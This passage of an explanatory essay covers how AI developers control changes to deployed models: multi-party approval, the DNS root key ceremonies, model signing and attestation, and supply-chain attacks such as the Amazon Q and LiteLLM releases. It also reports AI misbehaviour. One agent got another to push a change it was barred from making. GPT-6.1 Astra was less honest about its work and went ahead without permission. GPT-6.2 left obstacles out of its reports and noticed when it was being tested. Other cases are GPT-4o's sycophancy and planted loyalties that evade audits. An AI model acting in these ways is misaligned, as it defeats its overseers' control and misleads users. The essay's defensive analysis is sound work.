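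The assumption may also overstate the risk from insiders, since two dishonest employees have to find each other, which is dangerous for both. The risk from outsiders is probably higher than in the table, since an attacker with one engineer's account can use it to trick the next engineer.

A dishonest engineer may not need an accomplice if reviewers can miss a harmful change. Suppose they catch 70% of well-disguised ones (another invented number). The chance that a bad change gets through the team of five is about 1.5% with one attempt per dishonest engineer, instead of 0.1%. A dishonest engineer who can try three times without raising suspicion has about a 66% chance of getting a bad change through. For a small team, better reviewing probably helps more than adding a third approver.

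### The root key ceremonies

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists where to find .com, .org and the rest. Software around the world relies on one key, the root key signing key, to start checking that this information is genuine. Someone who secretly controlled the key could help forge addresses for much of the internet.

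Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key under a contract from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), published on the website of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), requires PTI to keep the key in tamper-resistant devices and three of seven cryptographic officers to take part before anyone can use a device. None of the officers may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and five of them are needed to recover that key.

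The two sites, in Virginia and California, have seven officers each. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 14, who come from 13 countries, along with the seven recovery holders and 12 backups. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they are volunteers who have passed a background check, and officers can be made to retire after five years. The operator replaces at most one officer per ceremony for length of service, so experienced people are always there to train the new one. The officers aren't wholly independent, since the operator selects them and offers to pay for their travel, but they are much more independent than five engineers on one team.

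At a ceremony, the officers use their own keys to open safe deposit boxes containing smart cards, then insert the cards into the device one at a time. The public policy sets the PIN on every card to 11223344, so the key's security depends on the locked boxes, the guarded rooms and the number of people watching, not on the PIN.

The most recent ceremony took place in Virginia on November 12, 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides its annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the computer's logs and a copy of the computer's operating system. Ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, a post on the blog of LACNIC, the Latin American internet address registry, an officer who had served for two years was pleased to report a first ceremony without exceptions to the script.

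The officers can't physically stop the operator from using the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the safe deposit boxes if the officers can't attend and there is no time to postpone, but the staff must film it and produce signed statements. So the three-of-seven rule mainly makes it very hard for the operator to use the key without outsiders finding out. This guarantee is weaker than it first appears, though still stronger than what users of an AI system usually get.

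These procedures are slow. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells officers to expect an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. Replacing the key takes years. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* says the latest replacement began in 2024, and the new key took over on October 11, 2026. ICANN said that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The operator will revoke the old key in January 2027.

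The operator copes with the slowness by getting approvals early. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists logs showing that, at the August ceremony, the operator produced separate signatures for going ahead with the October switch, delaying it, or backing out. If the switch had gone badly, the operator could have backed out without first flying people to California. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it also added a procedure for signing further ahead than usual when people or buildings might be unavailable for a long time.

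Each of the root operator's ceremonies approves a second key for the next quarter, and that key signs the root zone from day to day. An AI developer that changes its system several times a day can't bring in three volunteers from abroad for every change, but it could copy this arrangement. It could use a slow, well-witnessed procedure to change the list of approvers or the approval rule itself, and ordinary two-person approval for everything else. New weights for a major model are rare enough that they might justify the slow procedure too.

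### What developers say they enforce

In July 2023 Anthropic proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to critical live systems, and a colleague would have to approve each request for temporary access. Anthropic said it was putting these controls in place itself and that even small AI labs could do so.

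Anthropic's later report on the ASL-3 protections is more specific and narrower. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get short-lived authorisation from a second person. For code, Anthropic described extra reviews on "some changes", cryptographic signatures on all changes, and specific teams as owners of the most important files. It also expected its outside partners to have multi-party code review and approval controls for model deployments. Its remaining tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which matters because an attacker needs only one bypass.

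Approving access is different from approving a change. Under the rule for weights, two people agree to give one of them access, and that person then works alone until the permission expires. Like other temporary access, this protects mainly against outsiders, unless a second person must also approve each change.

By 2026, an AI model was the second party approving some of Anthropic's code changes. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, describes how the company divides its code by risk. Regulated or critical code still requires human approval. For lower-risk code, AI reviewers can approve changes, the system logs their reasoning, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. Whoever classifies a file as low-risk therefore also decides whether a person has to approve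 changes to it. This is the company's own description, and outsiders can't see how much code falls into each group.

xAI has said less about its rules, and most of what it has said came after something went wrong.

### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users who asked xAI's chatbot Grok for its instructions found a line in the system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

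On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot, which answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. It didn't say who had done it or how. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

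On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to code that fed into the bot, which had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. These included instructions to not worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremists. The company said the underlying model wasn't at fault, and it removed the old code.

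Mandatory review is the appropriate remedy for the first two incidents. In February nobody else had looked at the new line, and a colleague might well have objected to it. xAI had a review process by May, but an employee could get around it, so it lacked the technical block that makes two-person approval work. With a real block, the employee would have had to persuade a colleague or find a way to bypass the block. Mandatory review would probably have done little in July, because xAI never described that update as unauthorised. The reviewer would have had to notice that a code change revived old instructions, which testing is better at detecting.

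Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see changes, though usually after they go live. Later in July, Grok 4, a new model, gave its surname as "MechaHitler" after finding the joke on the web, and looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI fixed both problems with new lines in the prompt, and because the prompt was public, Willison (2025) could quote those lines and notice when the company added three words to one of them. This makes changes transparent as long as the servers run the published text. But someone who bypasses review can also leave the public copy unchanged, and publishing the official prompt doesn't reveal instructions that other code adds to it. Users had found the February line even though xAI had not published it.

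Monitoring can shorten the time a bad change is live, but it can't prevent the change. xAI promised a monitoring team in May, yet the faulty update in July still ran for 16 hours on one of the world's most public chatbots. Either the team wasn't fully in place, or it couldn't get the chatbot fixed quickly.

### Automatic approval and control of the tool

Reviewers who approve nearly everything can stop paying attention. The newsletter writer mvidmar reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of its requests for permission to act, and that in August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking by default on several plans. These users were approving actions on their own projects, so the figure doesn't measure code review. A high approval rate also doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be fine.

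A better test is to submit harmless changes with a planted flaw and count how many the reviewers approve. Clinton says that Anthropic staff similarly try to slip malicious changes past its AI reviewers, and that new AI reviewers can only post comments for a person to approve until they have earned trust. Human reviewers should be tested too, although they may resent it.

An administrator of the approval tool may be able to get a change through without fooling a reviewer, by switching off the approval rule for a minute, creating a second account to approve their own change, or adding a friend to the list of approvers. Editing the system prompt in a serving machine's memory avoids the tool altogether.

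The tool's settings therefore need at least as much protection as the system prompt. Any change to them should require two people, ideally from a team that doesn't write or release the product, and should alert someone else. If a test shows that an administrator can push a harmless change alone, then at least as many people can act alone as there are administrators, even if the official rule requires two people.

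### When AI writes most of the changes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company admits that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but they are a reasonable guide to how much reviewers have to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

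AI reviewers find things that people miss. According to Clinton, the share of proposed changes that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. When Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which had got past the checks of the time, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. But those bugs were accidents, so the result is weak evidence of how often an AI reviewer would catch a flaw that a clever engineer deliberately hid.

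Anthropic uses several AI reviewers on each change, each with a narrow task, and Clinton argues that they don't share biases and blind spots. This is plausible for mistakes that come from missing information or from a malicious instruction that reached only one reviewer, but less convincing if they all run on the same model. A weakness or secret loyalty in that model's weights would be in every reviewer, and probably in the author of the change too, so five copies would be closer to one approver than to five. It would help to use models from different developers and to keep a person in the process for anything that affects the next model's training.

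Agents can also ask other agents to make changes they can't make themselves. Anthropic assigned one agent to investigate faults and allowed it to read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but not to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's permissions have to include whatever it can get other agents to do. A list of people and accounts with push access is also incomplete if it omits the agents that can ask them to push changes.

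A person who approves a large AI-written change may have only read a description of it, seen that the tests and automated reviews passed, and accepted responsibility for releasing it. Their approval is no longer good evidence that anyone has read and understood every line, though it still can be for a small change to the system prompt. A company could have approvers record what they checked, such as whether they read the whole change or only the summary.

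A rule that the approver must be someone other than the author also depends on who counts as the author. Clinton describes engineers who direct Claude's work and own the final approval. If the record names Claude as the author, an engineer could ask for a harmful change and approve it without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the company has to treat the person who instructed the agent as the author and require someone else to approve the change.

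## Proving that the running system is the one that was approved

Two-person approval covers an exact version of a change, but someone could still put a different version on the servers or replace the approved one later. Nobody can read model weights, so a swap may go unnoticed. Google (2025) recommends signing models so that people can detect tampering at any stage from training to use. The developer hashes the approved files, signs the hash, and later checks that the files the servers load match it.

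### Fingerprinting and signing a model

Suppose a model has finished training and passed its tests. It consists of a terabyte of weights in a hundred files, some configuration files, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model.

The most common hash function, SHA-256, cuts each file into blocks of 64 bytes and starts from a fixed 256-bit number. It scrambles that number with the first block to get a new 256-bit number, scrambles the result with the second block, and so on until the last block, which gives the hash. If someone changes a single weight, about half of the bits in the hash change. To make a poisoned file with the same hash as the approved one, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

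Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the next step, in which software writes the path and hash of every file into a list called a manifest. Hashing files separately also saves time because processor cores can work in parallel. One core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs over eight minutes for a terabyte, while 20 cores need 25 seconds.

The developer then signs the manifest. This example uses RSA, an older signature scheme, with numbers far too small to be secure. The signer keeps the number 7 private and publishes 3 and 33. If the manifest's hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If an attacker has changed the manifest so that its hash is 5, the check fails because it still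 gives 4. Real RSA keys run to 600 digits or more, which makes it impractical to work out the private number from the public ones.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. One signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and, optionally, the datasets. It is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Developers can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a free signing service, which issues a certificate that lasts for minutes and is tied to the signer's login. With Sigstore, whoever checks the model states which identity they expect to have signed it, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

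### Checking the model before and after loading

The serving machine should do four things before it answers any requests:

1. It fetches the model files and the signed manifest.
2. It checks the signature against a public key that it already holds. If it downloaded the key along with the model, an attacker could replace both.
3. It hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest, rejecting any file that is missing, altered or not on the list.
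4. It loads the files only if everything matches, from storage that nobody can write to in the meantime.

Many developers compress the weights before serving them by rounding each number to fewer digits, a process called quantisation. This changes every hash, so the compressed version needs its own signature and a record linking it to the original. Sharif submitted a draft standard covering both versions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it. The draft cites a 2025 experiment in which attackers planted harmful changes in quantised models with an 88.7% success rate, while the models passed the standard security checks.

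A check done when a model loads can't detect a later swap, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically repeating the comparison on models already serving users. If the check runs every hour on the hour, an attacker can install a bad model at ten past and restore the good one at twenty past. If it runs once an hour at a random moment, each ten-minute swap has a one in six chance of being found, and an attacker who does this on ten different days has about an 84% chance (1 − (5/6)¹⁰) of being caught.

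Signing only the weights leaves most of the system open to change:

| What the attacker changes | Signature on the weights alone | Signatures on all parts, checked at loading |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Detects it at the next load | Detects it at the next load |
| System prompt | Misses it | Detects it if the server loads the prompt from a signed file |
| Safety filter or its threshold | Misses it | Detects it |
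| Tokenizer or configuration | Misses it | Detects it |
| Serving code | Misses it, and the new code can skip the check on the weights | Detects it only if something outside that code does the checking |
| Current weights, replaced with an older signed version | Misses it | Misses it, unless the server also checks the version |
| Prompt or weights in memory, after loading | Misses it | Misses it, unless something examines the memory again |

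An attacker may not need to touch the files on the server. Zhang and colleagues describe a server that fetches whichever model is tagged "latest" in the company's model store. Anyone who steals a password to the store can attach that tag to a poisoned model and wait for the server to restart. The attacker could also change the setting that determines where the server looks for its model. A signature check stops both attacks if the attacker lacks the signing key, and the company can set an alert for any change to the store that doesn't come from the official release account.

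### Records of where a release came from

A provenance record shows how the developer made a file, which a valid signature doesn't. It lists what a model or program was built from, the process used and who approved it. For a program, the record identifies the source code, the build service and its settings, and the hash of the finished file. A model's record would have to cover the training data, the training code and the weights that training started from. In 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources, model version and hardware as fields they planned to add to the signing format.

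SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far someone can trust such a record. At build level 1, a record exists, but a dishonest engineer could forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the instructions that engineers write for the build. Version 1.2, published in late 2025, added separate levels for source code, the highest of which requires two people to review each change.

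The interest in build records comes from two older attacks. In 2020 SolarWinds, a maker of network software, signed and shipped updates that intruders had added code to during the build. In 2024 a trusted developer on the XZ Utils project hid a backdoor in its release files.

SLSA fits the serving software better than it fits the weights. The software takes minutes to build, so a second build service can repeat the build and compare the results. Training takes months, and almost nobody can afford to repeat it. Engineers also restart it, adjust it and replace failed machines along the way, which makes a complete record much harder to produce.

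The Update Framework (TUF) deals with delivery, including the older signed version that gets past every check in the table. It gives separate keys to four roles:

- The root keys sign the list of keys that are valid for every role. The developer keeps them offline and can require several people to use them together.
- The targets keys sign the hashes of the files that users or servers may install.
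- The snapshot key signs a list of which versions belong together, so an attacker can't combine an old safety filter with a new model.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. If a server sees only an expired statement, it knows that someone may be hiding updates from it.

The timestamp key must stay online, so it is the easiest to steal, but a thief who has only that key can't get a new file accepted. A developer who used one key for everything would lose control of every release if an attacker stole it.

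### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The checks described so far happen inside the developer's own systems, so outsiders have to take the developer's word for them. A public append-only log gives outsiders a record they can check themselves. The developer adds the hash of each release, and software combines the entries in pairs, hashes each pair, then hashes pairs of those hashes until only one remains. If anyone alters or deletes an old entry, the final hash changes, and people who saved an earlier final hash can prove the tampering. They need only about 20 hashes to confirm that one entry is in a log of a million. The log's operator could show different logs to different people, so independent observers have to compare what they see.

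A log of releases still doesn't show what a particular server is running. Hardware attestation fills that gap: a chip in the server measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the server's administrators can't extract. Apple combines logs and attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's published design works like this:

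1. Apple enters the measurements of each server software release in a public log, and publishes the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can examine it.
2. When a server starts, its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and records a hash of what it loads.
3. A security chip creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the chip.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and the recorded hashes. Another certificate shows that the chip is genuine.
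5. The user's device obtains these statements for several servers, and checks each signature and whether the hashes match a release in the log.
6. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.

If an Apple engineer secretly installed different software on a server, the server's hashes would change and users' devices would stop sending it requests. The engineer could get the software into the log first, but then anyone could see the extra release. The design therefore makes it much harder to hide a release, including one meant for a few targeted users, but it doesn't stop Apple from releasing something harmful.

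Users still have to trust Apple, which designs and certifies the chips and writes the iPhone software that performs the check. Apple can change that software with another update. The chip also has to resist attacks by people with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers connected a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, an attack called TEE.fail. The attack didn't involve Apple's chips, but cloud companies use Intel's to make similar guarantees.

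Apple built the system mainly to protect the privacy of requests. Researchers who run the published software on their own machines use demonstration models, so they can study the code but learn little about how the live models behave. A developer could use the same design to log hashes of its weights and system prompt, proving that they haven't changed without publishing them. If the prompt is short, the developer would have to add secret random text before hashing it, or people could check guesses about the wording against the hash.

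### Which developers use these tools

NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format, which helps companies that download models and run them on their own servers. In 2025, Meta announced that AI features in WhatsApp would use a design similar to Apple's, with an outside log of software hashes. Google announced an attested service called Private AI Compute later that year.

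These services handle only part of the companies' AI traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't appear to publish hashes of the weights or prompts behind their main chatbots, so a user can't compare today's model with yesterday's. The companies may well run such checks internally. Anthropic recommended SLSA for AI models in the 2023 proposal that also called for two-party control, and it says it signs all its code changes. Neither statement shows whether a server would refuse to load unsigned weights. OpenAI signs its desktop apps and users' computers check those signatures, so the public evidence is best for the app, which has the least influence on what the model says.

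RAND's controls for deployed weights rely heavily on encryption. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the file, but an insider with the key can encrypt a poisoned file as easily as a good one.

### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI programming assistant, and its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installs. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, someone added code to the project on July 13, 2025, intending it to wipe users' data.

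An attacker got in through the automated build system. Outsiders could propose a change to a public project, and the system would build it automatically (AWS, 2025). The proposed code ran on a machine whose memory contained a token, a kind of password, for the project's source repository, and the attacker used such a build to copy the token. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the token had broader permissions than it should have had, so the attacker could add code directly to the repository. Version 1.84.0 then included that code automatically.

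AWS found the attack while investigating a report from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences about the build system. It revoked the token, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0. It also published the hash of the bad version, which lets companies search their computers for copies. AWS says that a syntax error kept the malicious code from executing. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says that the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. In both accounts, the attacker's mistake prevented the damage.

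A signature would not have helped, because the harmful code was in the repository before the build began, and the build record would have correctly listed Amazon's own repository as the source. A token without write permission would have stopped the attack, and so would requiring someone to approve a stranger's code before the system built it. If both had failed, a technical requirement that a second person review every change to the repository could still have caught the harmful code.

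### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM is a program that other software uses to send requests to over a hundred AI models, and people download it about 23 million times a week. After attackers first compromised its releases in March 2026, the company rebuilt its release pipeline with what LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) calls "stronger security gates". It also began signing its Docker images, the packaged copies that many companies run on their servers, but the new defences didn't stop the next attack.

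*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's account. On May 27 someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but never revoked it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token belonging to the owner of all the company's code repositories. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

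The attacker then tried to make the release program fetch its code from a malicious repository. This change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off that requirement. A release normally also needs approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. But LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it.

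LiteLLM (2026) says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a version that stole passwords and keys. That version was on PyPI, the main public store for Python software, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on October 21. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and that within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach.

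Revoking one key in May would have prevented the attack. The most promising check on the release itself was to compare the build record with the expected source. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the Docker image's build record listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source, while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names would catch the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss.

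It matters where that program runs. Inside LiteLLM's pipeline, the attacker could have used the owner's token to turn it off. On a customer's server, the attacker could not have reached it before the release arrived. Customers could also have protected themselves by asking for a version by its hash. For about two and a half hours the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both led to the bad build, so servers that asked for either one could fetch it automatically. (The drawback of asking by hash is that security patches don't arrive automatically either.)

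In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived certificates. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but it might not have stopped the October attack. The attacker used the company's real pipeline, so the signature would probably still have shown the expected signer.

### Stolen keys, training runs and bad files

Whoever controls a signing key can make a bad file look approved. OpenAI had to replace keys for its apps twice in 2026. On March 31, an automated job that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of the software library Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably didn't obtain the signing certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps. The job identified the library by a movable tag instead of an exact hash and set no minimum age for new packages.

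In May, malware from another library, TanStack, infected the computers of two OpenAI employees with access to source repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI was already introducing controls that would have blocked the malware but had not yet installed them on those two machines, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company found no sign of misuse in either case. For its Mac apps, it could check by comparing the releases it had intended to make with Apple's records, because Apple scans and registers Mac software before computers will open it normally. A developer would find it much harder to rule out misuse of a key that signs weights without leaving such a record.

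Hashes are also of little use while a model is training. Banerjee and Aarne note that the weights change at every step, so there is no stable hash to compare them with. They suggest saving the model's state at each step, but concede that this would probably take too much storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, even without the other records they want. Saving every thousandth step would take only 200 terabytes, but an attacker could then poison the data between saves.

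An auditor could in principle rerun the training between two saved versions and check whether the hashes match. The hashes usually wouldn't match, even if everyone was honest, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions varies between runs. If a computer keeps three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Even a tiny difference in the weights gives a completely different hash. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training methods that produce exactly the same weights every time.

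A match between the approved model and the running one doesn't show that the model behaves well. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for recording where digital files come from, discusses attacks that hide a malicious payload in a model's less important layers. Signatures protect against such changes if the attacker makes them after signing. But if someone poisoned the training data before then, the developer will sign the poisoned model, every server will accept it, and each later check will confirm that nothing has changed. The developer has to test how the model behaves to find such problems.

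## Testing a change, releasing it in stages and handling urgent patches

A careful developer tests an ordinary update against the current version, using a rule for passing that it wrote down beforehand. It then releases the update to a small share of users, watches the results, and keeps the old version ready to restore. In an emergency there isn't time for all of these steps, so the developer also has to decide in advance which ones it can skip.

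### Testing against the current version

The developer puts the same test questions to the new model and the current one, because a score is hard to interpret on its own. If the new model gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of dangerous questions, that is an improvement on a current rate of 4% but a problem if the current rate is 1%. The developer tests both versions with the system prompt, safety filters and tools that users will get, because testing the weights alone can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together.

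Detecting a small difference between two versions takes a large test. Suppose the current version fails on 1% of questions and the new one on 2%. In a test of 1,000 questions, the current version would fail about 10 and the new one about 20. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 5, so a gap of 10 could still be luck. With 10,000 questions, the failures would be about 100 and 200, and chance would typically produce a gap of less than 20.

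In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of such a comparison. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and readier to press on with a task without asking permission. One improvement was that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described this as a trade-off, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

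Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was not better than the previous release on everything either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. They had also become easier to jailbreak, so the company adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so this makes every other result a little less reliable.

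A rule that nothing may get worse would block almost every update. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests, and each has a 5% chance of showing a decline when nothing has really changed. The chance of at least one false decline is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If the developer repeats each test that shows a decline and counts only declines that appear both times, the chance falls to about 22%.

A more useful rule might block a release if any safety test gets worse by more than a stated margin on two runs, or if two of five expert testers object. It should also name the person who makes the final decision if the results conflict. The developer should write the rule down before seeing any results, because people who have worked on an update for weeks can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad one.

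### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, even though the update had gone through most of the normal release process. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer explanation, describes the testing and the decision to release.

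The update combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. During this kind of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with a mix of reward signals and changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

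A small invented example shows how that can happen. Say the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for a share w of the total, the honest answer wins as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

which is true when w is below one third. One adjustment that raises the thumbs' share from nothing to 20% does no visible harm, and neither does another that would do the same. With both, the share is 40% and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI does test the combined model before release, but only a test that measures flattery would reveal the problem.

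OpenAI did not require such a test before a release. The update did well on the standard question sets on mathematics, coding, general conversation and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. But those reactions included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training, so the model's good score isn't surprising.

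Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one felt slightly off. They worried mostly about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. The numbers were good, though, and OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It says only that "we" made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether one manager overruled the testers or a committee discussed their concerns.

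OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the company knew that the model was behaving badly. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday they began returning all users to the previous version. That took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the flattering model for around five days, including two after OpenAI had recognised the problem.

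OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement.
- Tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

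The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits the first promise, because the reasons were honesty and overstepping rather than dangerous knowledge. Smaller updates rarely make the news, and outsiders still can't check how often a tester's doubts stop one.

### What a staged release can find

A staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches before someone notices. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and gives 1% of them to the new version. If the new version has a fault that occurs once in r conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

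P = 1 − (1 − 1/r)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/r)

A fault that occurs once in r conversations has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3r conversations. At a million conversations a day in the 1% group, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations appears about ten times a day, and one that occurs once in 10 million has a 95% chance of appearing within about 30 days.

| Share of users | Conversations a day | Wait for a 1-in-100,000 fault | Wait for a 1-in-10-million fault |
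|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | About 7 hours | About 30 days |
| 10% | 10 million | About 43 minutes | About 3 days |
| 100% | 100 million | About 4 minutes | About 7 hours |

(The waits are for a 95% chance of at least one occurrence.)

Few developers will keep an update at 1% for a month, and doing so with a security patch makes no sense. The rarer fault will therefore usually reach everyone and occur about ten times a day. That may be acceptable if the model gives a slightly wrong recipe, but not if it encourages suicide. The developer has to look for a fault that serious with targeted tests instead of waiting for it to appear.

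The first occurrence of a fault takes the same number of conversations at any stage, so releasing to a small group doesn't make that occurrence less harmful. It reduces the harm done while people notice, argue and act. If they need two days, the more common fault occurs about 20 times at 1% release and about 2,000 times at full release. OpenAI took roughly two days to recognise what was wrong with GPT-4o, and by then every user had it.

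These waits also depend on somebody recognising the fault when it occurs. If users report one case in ten and no monitor catches the rest, the wait for the rarer fault at 1% grows from 30 days to 300. Flattery is harder to recognise, because each flattering answer looks harmless and the user often enjoys it. To detect it, the developer has to decide beforehand what to measure, then compare averages across the two groups.

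However long a trial lasts, it won't reveal a fault that nobody in the trial group triggers. An update tested in October may mishandle the tax return questions people ask in April, and one tested by the company's own staff may fail in Portuguese. Choosing the group at random from all users helps with language and country, but not with dates or events that haven't happened yet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026 for professional use and for developers building it into other products, and began offering a version for everyday conversation in ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The professionals and developers could reveal a lot about programming errors but probably less about how the model treats a lonely teenager, and the everyday users got a different version anyway.

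The same limit applies to behaviour planted on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning finished models from the outside largely failed to reveal planted loyalties that checks of the training data could find.

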